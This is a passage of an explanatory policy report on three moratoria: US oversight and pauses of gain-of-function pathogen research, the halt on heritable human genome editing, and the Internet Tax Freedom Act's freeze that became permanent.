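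By the end of 2024 the review group had examined four projects, according to *Research Reviews*, a page kept by ASPR, the HHS office for health emergencies. Two were flu projects that the 2014 pause had stopped. NIH referred them in 2018, the group accepted both with changes, and funding was available again in 2019. NIH referred a third project in 2019 and a fourth in 2024, and the group rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in both as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but no part of the 2024 one.

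Two of these four projects were among the eleven that the pause had stopped without an exemption. The other nine never reached the group, presumably because they ended, changed direction or fell outside the new definition. New proposals produced two referrals in seven years.

Critics took the low number as a sign that NIH was not sending the group everything it should. The staff who made the referrals worked for the agency that wanted to fund the research, and HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated," the phrase that determined whether a proposal was referred. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department write a standard for the phrase. By December 2025 HHS had not followed GAO's advice on making referrals consistent. The Congressional Research Service found that HHS was the only department to set up a review process.

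Defenders could answer that the category was always meant to be small, since the advisory board had coined the phrase "of concern" for a small subset of experiments. The group also refused two projects out of four, which suggests that its review was not a formality. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, defended American policies on pathogen research as a whole, telling a Senate committee that they were arguably the most rigorous in the world and that each had taken years of expert work (Wolinetz, 2024).

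Four cases cannot settle this, because the same number would result if few scientists proposed such experiments, if the prospect of a review led them to propose something else, or if NIH staff overlooked cases. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many proposals NIH considered and cleared without a referral, and on what grounds. GAO found that HHS shared figures on its higher-risk pathogen projects with other federal officials but not more widely. Following Inglesby's 2017 suggestion would have supplied some of the missing evidence.

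### What a funding pause does not reach

In 2014 the U.S. government was acting as a funder. It could decline to fund a kind of research, and it could attach conditions to its grants, as NIH had done with its recombinant DNA guidelines, which NIH (2026) still lists as a term of its awards. Foreign laboratories that accepted American money also had to accept the conditions. But companies that spent their own money, and foreign laboratories funded by their own governments, had not agreed to any conditions and had no American funding to lose by continuing.

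The source of money for a single experiment can matter even at a university with many federal grants. In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus. Officials at NIH's infectious disease institute complained that they had learned of the work from the news. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to clear them with the institute.

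American law does bind private laboratories in one respect, through the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain listed pathogens and toxins, whoever funds the work. But the disputed experiments may produce something that is not on the list. Stopping a whole class of experiments in every American laboratory would require a new statute, as the government acknowledges in a footnote to its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the earlier rules.

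### The 2024 policy and the second pause

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the dispute. NIH had funded a nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the pandemic was first detected. Some people argued that the 2014 pause and the P3CO framework should have covered this project. NIH concluded that the project did not meet the criteria of either. Senator Rand Paul proposed that a separate board, rather than the agency making the grant, vote on whether high-risk research could be funded.

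In May 2024 the Biden White House published a policy intended to improve the existing system. It sorted research into two categories, both subject to review by the research institution and the funding agency. The first covered experiments of concern on a wider range of dangerous agents. The second covered pathogens with pandemic potential and lowered the P3CO threshold, so that the illness had to be only "moderate to severe" and experiments that helped a pathogen overcome existing immunity also counted. Institutions had a year to prepare before the policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

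On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy and stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research," according to NIH's *Implementation Update*. In a June notice, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, NIH defined such research as work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more contagious. NIH would terminate such work by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in place. Grantees had 13 days to report affected projects, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

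The 2014 pause left the existing safety rules in force while officials wrote better ones. The 2025 order set aside the 2024 policy before it took effect, with no replacement ready. That July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) said it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of the sudden pandemic that people feared from the flu experiments.

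### What the promised policy prohibits

The White House missed its 120-day deadline by more than ten months and approved the new policy on July 20, 2026. The policy applies to any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function work if it meets two tests. It must seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of doing so, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences." The outcomes are:

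1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things;
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it;
3. making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable or more transmissible;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
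7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research that meets both tests cannot receive federal money. If an outcome is only possible, the project counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after an independent review body confirms that it stays outside the prohibited category. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

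| Rule | Agents covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new money until a review was complete |
| 2017 framework | Likely pandemic pathogens, in enhanced form | Department review before funding |
| 2024 policy | Wider range of dangerous agents and possible pandemic pathogens | Review by institution and agency; displaced before it began |
| 2025 pause | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease | Money suspended or terminated |
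| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | Ban on funding some research, outside review for the rest |

The new system responds to some of the complaints about P3CO. The review body would publish annual reports and could audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers declared that the rules did not apply. Researchers now judge first, in writing, whether the rules apply to their work, and they and their institutions can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if they fail to comply. This gives scientists a strong reason to avoid research that might be covered, and it is hard to tell what is covered. For example, a significant consequence can be a surge in hospital admissions or trade losses in agriculture.

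Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules, thought agencies could apply these in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believed the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). These are predictions, since no agency had yet applied the rules to a grant.

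The policy uses nearly all the leverage that federal funding provides. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must also report its privately funded work of this kind every year. The government can only "strongly encourage" institutions without such funding to adopt similar safeguards, and it warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for it.

### Where the second pause stands

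The suspension continued after the policy was published. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, keeps the identified projects on hold until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. The policy set deadlines of 90 days for the body (October 18) and 120 days for guidance to institutions (November 17). As of early December 2026, ASPR had announced only that a federally funded research center would run the body, with further details to come "at a later date." The conditions for lifting the pause therefore appear unmet, and it appears to be still in force after nineteen months.

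When NIH lifts the pause, not all of the 40 projects will resume. Those that NIH clears or the review body approves can apply for their funding again. Any that meet the new definition will lose federal support under a ban with no end date, though the White House must review the policy at least every four years.

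## Heritable human genome editing: a halt with no end date

Heritable human genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo so that the resulting child and the child's descendants carry the change. Since 2015 the main scientific bodies have said that nobody should start a pregnancy this way yet, and many governments prohibit it. This moratorium, like the American pause on gain-of-function funding, has no end date, but in many countries it also applies to private clinics.

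### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Approved gene-editing treatments change somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, for sickle cell disease. Such treatments are hard to deliver to the right organ and can cost millions of dollars per patient, but a bad edit would probably harm only the person treated, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains. An embryo starts as one cell, so a single injection in a laboratory dish could in theory change every cell of the body, including the future eggs or sperm. Lucas Harrington, a scientist and entrepreneur, has said embryo editing could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. A mistake would also spread to every cell, and later generations could inherit it.

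One danger is unintended edits. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, sometimes in the wrong place, and the cell then repairs the break. Sometimes the cell does this badly and loses a stretch of DNA or even a whole chromosome. Early human embryos are especially bad at this kind of repair. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared CRISPR with base editors, which change a single letter of DNA and cut only one strand. In embryos treated with CRISPR, more than a third of the tests for large deletions did not detect the targeted stretch at all, possibly because the cell had lost it. In the base-edited embryos, every such test gave a normal result.

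The Columbia University team posted those findings in June 2026. When *Nature* published the study in September, the researchers reported some large deletions after base editing too, though far fewer than with CRISPR, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Dieter Egli, who led the study, concluded that doctors cannot yet use the method safely.

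The other danger is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells do not all carry the same edits. About a day after fertilization, the embryo is still one cell but has already copied its chromosomes, so it holds four copies of the target gene instead of two. The editor may change some copies and miss others, so the daughter cells inherit different versions. Jerabek and colleagues found mosaicism at one gene in seven of nine embryos. Injecting the editor earlier might prevent it, but they had too little data to tell. Clinics cannot screen out mosaicism, because they can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may differ from the rest.

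### The 2015 summit

In March 2015, before anyone had published an experiment on editing human embryos, two groups of scientists called for restraint. The first group, writing in *Nature*, wanted scientists not to edit human reproductive cells, even in the laboratory. It included Edward Lanphier, who chaired an industry group called the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. The second group, writing in *Science*, discouraged any use in patients but wanted research to continue. It included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, and Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR. In April a team in Guangzhou reported that it had tried to repair a gene in 86 embryos that could never have developed to birth, and had found the intended repair in only four.

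That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington, with Baltimore as chair. The organizers declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Regulators would also have to oversee any clinical use. Laboratory research could continue, as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

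The organizers did not call for a ban, and they avoided the word "moratorium." They set no end date and proposed only revisiting the question regularly. They did not explain who would decide that society had reached a consensus, or whether one country's consensus was enough. Scientists could work toward the safety condition by doing experiments, but nobody was responsible for meeting the consensus condition.

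### A limit on the regulator

Two weeks after the summit, Congress passed a rider that has blocked clinical use in the United States ever since. The rider had begun in the House's FDA spending bill that June. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported that the same bill would have had religious experts help to review a report on embryos with three genetic parents. Business Insider's *Congress just put a massive roadblock in the way* described the final provision as a ban on federal money for embryo-editing research, but the rider restricted the FDA, and a separate, older provision already restricted that money.

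In the United States, anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, and the trial may begin thirty days later unless the agency objects. A version of the rider quoted in FDA Law Blog's *Senate and House Lawmakers Add to FDA's To-Do List* barred the agency only from spending money to "review or approve" applications involving embryos with heritable modifications. Read literally, it might have allowed a trial to start by default because the FDA could not object. The law Congress passed prevents this by forbidding the FDA to acknowledge such an application and treating the application as never received, so the trial may not begin.

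This limit on the regulator therefore works as a ban on the technology, and it applies equally to privately funded companies and universities. It does not cover laboratory work that never leads to a pregnancy, which is why Egli's team could edit embryos with private and foreign funding. Its wording has caused other disputes because it also blocks so-called three-parent IVF, which replaces faulty DNA outside the cell nucleus with a donor's and which Britain allows under license. The wording mentions only embryos, so Jacob Sherkow, a law professor quoted by the Illinois News Bureau, sees "strong arguments" that it does not cover editing sperm and eggs.

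Congress has renewed the rider every year. It came closest to lapsing in May 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out of the draft bill for the next year. In *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, Darnovsky (2019) objected that the country was about to lose its barrier to reckless experiments only months after a scientist in China had announced the birth of edited twins. In June the full committee restored the rider by voice vote.

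The short debate supports Gersen's doubt that yearly expiry leads to careful review. Sanford Bishop, the subcommittee's chairman, said he had left the rider out to start a discussion that had not taken place in all the years the rider had been in force, according to Wagner, in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, thought the committees that write health policy should settle the matter, but she accepted the rider anyway.

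Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a breast cancer survivor, told colleagues that she might have passed a dangerous mutation to her children and that she hoped research could one day remove it from the family. But a parent with one faulty copy of a gene passes it to about half of the embryos, and clinics can already test for it and choose embryos without it. Jeff Fortenberry, whose daughter had needed twelve heart operations, argued that medicine had saved her by combining innovation with ethics, and he warned against "maverick bioengineers."

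The House included the rider again in its spending bill for fiscal 2027 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). It passed the bill on June 4, 2026, and the Senate received it four days later.

### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos his team had edited with CRISPR. Their father had HIV, and the team had tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Neither twin received the natural variant that protects some people from HIV, and one of them kept a normal copy of the gene, so she may have gained no resistance. A third edited child was born later.

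The experiment met neither of the 2015 summit's conditions. Nobody had shown that the method was safe, and the public had not debated this use of it. The experiment also met little medical need, since clinics can wash a father's sperm to avoid transmitting HIV. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 prohibited altering the genes of embryos for reproduction. The team forged its ethics approval, and Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* notes that it also doctored laboratory results so that men with HIV could become fathers. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development.

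The 2003 rules carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with illegal medical practice. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. BioEdge reports that China then amended its criminal code, effective March 2021, to make it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. A 2024 guideline also prohibits clinical research in germline genome editing. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*, officials would reconsider after safety is settled and there is "broad social consensus." They adopted the summit's conditions almost word for word and, like the summit, did not explain how anyone would know that such a consensus existed.

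The halt had mixed results in this case. The norm did not stop He Jiankui, a determined researcher who had a fertility clinic's cooperation. Several American scientists knew of the plan or the pregnancy beforehand, and some advised against it, but none told the public. He Jiankui went ahead despite the objections, though similar ones from colleagues had stopped Berg in 1971. His punishment did show other researchers what could happen if they broke the norm, and within little more than two years China made it a crime to break the previously unenforced rule.

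### A moratorium or a pathway

Scientists agreed that the experiment that produced the twins should not have been done, but they disagreed about what to do next. The second summit was meeting in Hong Kong when the news broke, and its organizers condemned the work. They also proposed defining a "translational pathway," a set of criteria that a first legitimate trial would have to meet.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They wanted every country to pledge that it would approve no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established that its people broadly agreed. The group thought that the 2015 summit's softer language had failed to restrain He Jiankui, and that writing criteria for a trial assumed there should be one. Berg signed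 the call, while Baltimore had chaired both summits, whose organizers chose not to ask for a moratorium.

Robert Lechler, president of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, agreed that clinical use should stay prohibited. But in the Academy's *President's reaction*, he called the term "moratorium" unhelpful and any fixed period largely arbitrary. He preferred to let the new international committees do their work. Opponents of a moratorium could also point out that many countries already had rules. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) summarizes a survey of 106 countries, 96 of which had relevant laws, guidelines or treaties.

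Neither camp wanted a trial soon or wanted to stop laboratory research, so they differed less in practice than they appeared to. They disagreed mainly about what would happen by default. Under the *Nature* proposal, the pledge would expire after five years unless countries renewed it, and each country would then have to decide, whereas under the criteria nothing would change until somebody met them.

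In September 2020 an international commission set up by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society published criteria for heritable editing. It advised against any pregnancy from an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make the intended change and no others. It would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, and to couples with little or no chance of having a healthy, genetically related child in another way. The commission also found it "difficult to envision" a test that could confirm, before implantation, that all of an embryo's cells carried the right edit, so a trial that met its criteria was a long way off.

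The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its own committee after the twins' birth, and in 2019 its director-general asked regulators not to allow further clinical work for the time being. The committee's reports, published in July 2021, dealt mostly with governance. They recommended a registry of research and a way to report unethical experiments, because the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans had no such way to report them. The committee did not propose a moratorium. In 2023 the organizers of a third summit, in London, found that both the evidence on safety and the public debate were incomplete.

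### Ten more years

On May 27, 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), their reasons were unsolved safety problems, weak regulation, and the lack of both ethical agreement and a compelling medical need. They wanted to strengthen legal prohibitions and deny funding, equipment and academic credit to anyone who proceeded without approval. The signatories represent people who develop somatic treatments, and they said they feared that a premature attempt on embryos would damage public trust in their own field. That interest may help explain why they found no compelling medical need, though it does not make their safety argument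 wrong.

Earlier that month, Stanford law professor Hank Greely had told a regulators' meeting that the matter was not urgent. He saw no good use for the technology yet and little money in it, according to Foong, in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. In June, however, Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that a California company, Bootstrap Bio, was raising money for embryo editing. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, and Preventive, a San Francisco company founded by Harrington, announced plans in the following months. Neither had disclosed which diseases it would target, according to Palmgren (2025), in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*.

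Preventive raised $30 million. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reports that its investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Of the other start-ups, Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics closed by the following spring, because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. One of Manhattan's founders, Cathy Tie, has since started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and within its regulations.

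In November 2025, the three societies replied in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, accusing the companies of putting the whole field's reputation at risk. They also changed the terms of the halt, saying embryo editing should remain off-limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety across several generations, including long-term data from monkeys or other primates. A macaque takes roughly four years to become fertile, so following several generations could easily take more than ten years. Within six months, a moratorium with an end date had gained conditions that may not be met by that date. The societies added that ethical concerns would remain even after the conditions were met.

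### The arguments in 2026

The Columbia experiments restarted the debate in June 2026. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, said that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American university laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Any such agreement would have been stricter than the 2015 summit's terms, which allowed laboratory research. Researchers in China had been base-editing embryos since 2017. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) found the science exciting but asked for a temporary moratorium on heritable use.

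Supporters of the companies argue that it is easier to correct a few cells before a disease begins than billions of cells afterward. Egli agrees that this would be more efficient in principle, but he would not choose editing where other methods can prevent the disease. Clinics can usually prevent it by testing IVF embryos and implanting a healthy one. This fails only when every embryo is certain to inherit the condition. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that, for the 19 diseases examined, fewer than a dozen American births a year are in this category. In sub-Saharan Africa, however, thousands of couples may be certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

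Both opponents and some enthusiasts cite how rare these cases are. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) lists the lack of medical need among its reasons to wait at least another ten years. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that curing disease offered no real benefit and that the technology's purpose was enhancement, such as taller or smarter children. Traits like intelligence depend on many genes and on upbringing, so a few edits may not do what Berry's audience hoped. But his argument weakens the companies' assurance that they only want to prevent disease, because a business cannot survive on a dozen such customers a year.

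Some bioethicists doubted the moratorium for other reasons. Kerry Bowman of the University of Toronto asked in Gizmodo "to what end" scientists would wait if nobody planned research or public discussion for those ten years. He still opposed any use until there was wider agreement. James Hughes, another bioethicist, would allow editing once it is safe and thought existing agencies, including the FDA, could judge when that was, though the rider prevents the FDA from doing so.

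### What the halt prevented

Much of the restraint came from technical problems. Edited embryos kept coming out damaged or mosaic, and most scientists would have held back even without the American rider. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos for research in Oregon, told Undark that in six years in the field he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to take the work to the clinic until several companies appeared in 2025. For most of its first decade, then, the rider prohibited something that hardly anyone in the United States was ready to try.

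The technology's immaturity alone would not have stopped everyone. He Jiankui produced three gene-edited children with the cruder tools of 2018. Better evidence that the law matters has emerged since 2025. Preventive has looked at doing its research abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal according to a reporter interviewed by KQED. Before it closed, Manhattan Genomics said it was advocating a change to the rider. Companies would have little reason to do either if only technical obstacles held them back. Private contracts also restrict the work. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses some of the main editing tools, forbids their use on the human germline.

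Researchers have used the time better than legislators have. They have developed gentler editing tools and learned how embryos respond to damaged DNA, and the 2020 commission set out what a first trial would require. Public discussion has been more limited. A review of ten years of public surveys and discussion groups found that participants were mostly white and highly educated. In a 2020 poll of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing to treat a baby's serious disease, but majorities in 16 also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so either result could be presented as a consensus.

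The rider has also kept the FDA from preparing for a possible end to the halt. Because the agency cannot acknowledge an application, its reviewers have little occasion to work out what evidence of safety they would accept. Peter Marks, then a senior FDA official, suggested that the United States might have to reconsider its ban if other countries allowed the practice, according to Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*. In that case, Congress would be deciding under competitive pressure, and the FDA would never have examined a proposed trial.

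## Internet taxes: a three-year freeze that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, restricted state and local governments in order to help a technology spread, whereas the rider on embryo editing restricts a federal agency in order to block one. The act froze certain taxes on the internet for three years while a commission was supposed to work out how governments should tax it. That same year, WTO members first promised not to charge duties on downloads. The commission failed to reach the agreement the law required. Congress extended the freeze eight times and made it permanent in 2016. Supporters of a freeze on AI rules now cite the act as a model.

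### What the act barred and what it left alone

The act bans two kinds of tax. The first is a tax on internet access, the service that connects a home or business to the internet. A state may not add its sales tax to the monthly bill from a company such as Comcast or AT&T, whether it charges the customer or the company. The second is a "multiple or discriminatory" tax on electronic commerce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), a tax is multiple if two states tax the same sale and neither gives credit for tax paid to the other. The state, county and city where a sale takes place may still each tax it. A tax is discriminatory if it treats an online sale worse than a similar sale made another way, for instance if a book is taxed at a higher rate on a bookstore's website than in the store.

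Suppose a household pays $60 a month for internet access in a place where state and local sales taxes total 6.6 percent, the average rate that GAO's *Internet Access Tax Moratorium* (2006) gives for Kansas. The act keeps the state from adding $3.96 in tax to each bill, or $47.52 a year. If the same household buys a $60 coffee maker from a local store's website, the store still charges $3.96 in tax, as it would at the counter. But the act bars the state from putting a 10 percent tax on website orders alone.

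If the company bundles the household's internet access with $40 of television service, and the state taxes television service, the company adds $2.64 in tax. If its books do not separate the two charges, the state may tax the full $100 and collect $6.60.

The act never prevented states from taxing a provider's net income or property, or from collecting the fees that pay for emergency calls and subsidized telephone service. The amended statute, which the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* reprints, also excludes regulatory proceedings unrelated to tax. An access provider loses the act's protection if it does not offer customers software to screen out material harmful to minors, and a commercial website loses it if it gives minors open access to such material.

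### The separate rule on online shopping

A 1992 Supreme Court ruling, *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota*, made online shopping effectively tax-free, though many people thought the act had done so. The Court held that a state could not make a retailer collect its tax unless the retailer had a physical presence there, such as a store or warehouse. Customers were supposed to pay the tax to their own state, but few did. By 2004 most consumers considered online purchases tax-free, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Congress Bans States from Taxing Internet Access* (2004).

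States stood to lose much more revenue from *Quill* than from the act, at least at first. GAO estimated that states and localities would lose between $300 million and $3.8 billion in sales tax on internet purchases in 2000. The range was wide because online sales were hard to document, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Estimates of Sales Tax Loss Due to Internet Vary Widely*. A later estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Sales and Use Taxes and Internet Commerce* put the loss at about $8 billion in 2003.

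The Supreme Court overturned the physical presence rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* in June 2018. South Dakota had required out-of-state sellers to collect its tax if they made more than $100,000 in sales or 200 separate transactions there each year, and the Court accepted that these sales were a sufficient connection to the state. Other states soon adopted similar rules. The act did not prohibit these rules, because a sales tax that applies equally online and in stores is neither multiple nor discriminatory.

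The two subjects do overlap at one point. The act bars states from requiring a seller to collect tax solely because residents can reach the seller's website on an out-of-state server. Some store chains set up separate internet subsidiaries, or placed internet kiosks in their stores, and claimed on this basis that their online sales were exempt from collection. Critics called this an abuse of the law.

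### A commission that could not agree

Congress wanted the three years to be used for study, so it created a nineteen-member Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce and gave it eighteen months to examine how governments in the United States and abroad taxed internet transactions. Three members came from the federal government, eight from state and local government, and eight from the internet industry, telephone companies, local retailers and consumer groups.

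The law allowed the commission to report only findings and recommendations that two-thirds of its members supported, which meant thirteen votes. Seven members could therefore block any proposal, and state and local officials held eight seats. The rule protected the states from a plan they had not accepted, but it also gave supporters of the freeze little reason to compromise, since Congress could renew the freeze whether or not the commission reached agreement.

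In March 2000 the commission voted 10 to 8 to send Congress a report recommending severe limits on internet taxes, according to InternetNews' *Taxing Commission Approves Report to Congress*. The Bangor Daily News' *Leveling e-commerce* counted eleven supporters, two short of the required two-thirds. Nextgov's *E-commerce taxation report on to Congress* (2000) reported that two-thirds of the members agreed that Congress should address consumer privacy and the gap between people with and without internet access. Neither recommendation addressed how to tax the internet. Several members complained that the majority had ignored the two-thirds rule and left out some minority views.

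The Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce delivered its report on April 12, 2000, and closed its offices with eighteen months of the freeze remaining. Congress appointed no successor and from then on treated each deadline mainly as a decision about how long to extend the freeze.

### Eight extensions

| Law passed | Freeze ran to | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | October 2001 | Original freeze |
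| November 2001 | November 2003 | None |
| December 2004 | November 2007 | Covered DSL, excluded internet telephony |
| October 2007 | November 2014 | Broader definition of access, narrower grandfather clause |
| September 2014 | December 11, 2014 | None |
| December 2014 | October 2015 | None |
| September 2015 | December 11, 2015 | None |
| December 2015 | December 22, 2015 | None |
| December 2015 | October 2016 | None |
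| February 2016 | No end date | Set June 30, 2020, as the end of the grandfather clause |

The freeze lapsed twice, first from October 21 to November 28, 2001 (Congressional Research Service, 2004), and later for thirteen months. In September 2003 the House voted to make the freeze permanent, but in November the Senate's leaders withdrew a similar bill because senators could not agree on how to define internet access.

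Most legislatures were out of session when the second gap began, and InternetNews' *'Net Tax Ban Renewal Hopes Fade for 2003* (2003) predicted that states would hesitate to adopt new access taxes while a federal bill was pending. When Congress renewed the freeze in December 2004, it backdated the law to November 1, 2003, so the law did not protect new access taxes that states had adopted during the gap.

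The governors defended a temporary freeze. In a policy statement quoted in InternetNews' *Governors*, they said Congress had set an end date partly because the internet "was still in its infancy" and nobody knew how new technologies would affect the industry. Senator Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, who argued the states' case in the Senate, proposed a two-year extension for the same reason. But he told colleagues that he had yet to meet a senator who really wanted to tax internet access. That made a permanent freeze hard to oppose. A senator who voted against renewal could be accused of raising every household's internet bill, and each state had little money at stake.

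Congress attached the last five extensions to spending laws. One moved the deadline by only eleven days, and none changed the terms of the freeze. Congress then made the freeze permanent in the Trade Facilitation and Trade Enforcement Act, a law mainly about customs enforcement, which took effect in February 2016. The original reason for a temporary freeze no longer applied, because the internet was no longer in its infancy. Under the governors' reasoning, Congress would have had to decide how to tax a mature industry. Instead, it relied on how long the freeze had lasted and kept a rule that nearly everyone had grown used to.

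### What counts as internet access

In 1998 most home internet users dialed up over a telephone line, and Congress excluded telecommunications services from its definition of internet access so that states could keep taxing telephone calls. Then telephone companies began selling DSL, a faster connection over the same lines. Many states classed DSL as a telecommunications service and taxed it, but did not tax equally fast connections from cable companies. By 2004, 27 states were collecting tax on DSL lines, according to Pew.

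The 2004 law brought DSL under the freeze. States that were already taxing it could continue until November 2005, except Wisconsin, which had an extra year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends Internet Tax Moratorium to 2007* (2004), a law firm's summary, describes these exemptions as necessary to win enough votes. Congress also excluded telephone service that runs over the internet (VoIP) from the freeze, because states feared losing telephone tax revenue as calls moved online. The exclusion covers only services that charge, so anyone with an untaxed connection can call friends on a free service such as Skype without paying tax, while customers with ordinary telephones often pay it.

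The next dispute was over whether states could tax the capacity that internet providers buy from other companies to carry their customers' traffic. GAO concluded in 2006 that they could, because the freeze covered only the service sold to the final user. Telecommunications companies disagreed, and officials in four of the eight states GAO examined had stopped or planned to stop collecting such taxes. In 2007 Congress rewrote the definition of internet access to include telecommunications that a provider buys to supply it. The same law protected email and online storage even when customers buy them separately from a connection.

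Congress also made exceptions for particular states. One clause in the 2007 law protects a state business tax enacted between January 1932 and January 1936. By 2007, the act had grown from a simple freeze into a detailed tax code for internet access, which states and companies had negotiated one technology at a time.

### From thirteen taxing states to none

The grandfather clause allowed a state to continue taxing internet access if it had a law authorizing the tax and was enforcing it before October 1, 1998. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia qualified. By 2016 only Hawaii, New Mexico, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin claimed to collect the tax, and North Dakota had already voted to end its tax effective mid-2017.

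The number of exempt states fell because states gave up their taxes voluntarily and could not easily reverse the decision. The 2007 law made this explicit by withdrawing the exemption from states that had repealed their taxes or announced that they would no longer apply them to access. No other state could join the list, so it could only get shorter. With each repeal, fewer members of Congress represented a state that would lose money when the exemption ended. After June 30, 2020, no state could tax internet access.

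The seven states were collecting a combined $563 million a year, according to a survey reported in 2014. That was much more than the Congressional Budget Office expected in 2003, when it estimated that states with taxes from before 1998 would lose $80 million to $120 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of their total tax revenue, if the exemption ended. Texas, one of the largest collectors, told GAO it had raised about $50 million in 2004, roughly one-sixth of one percent of its tax revenue.

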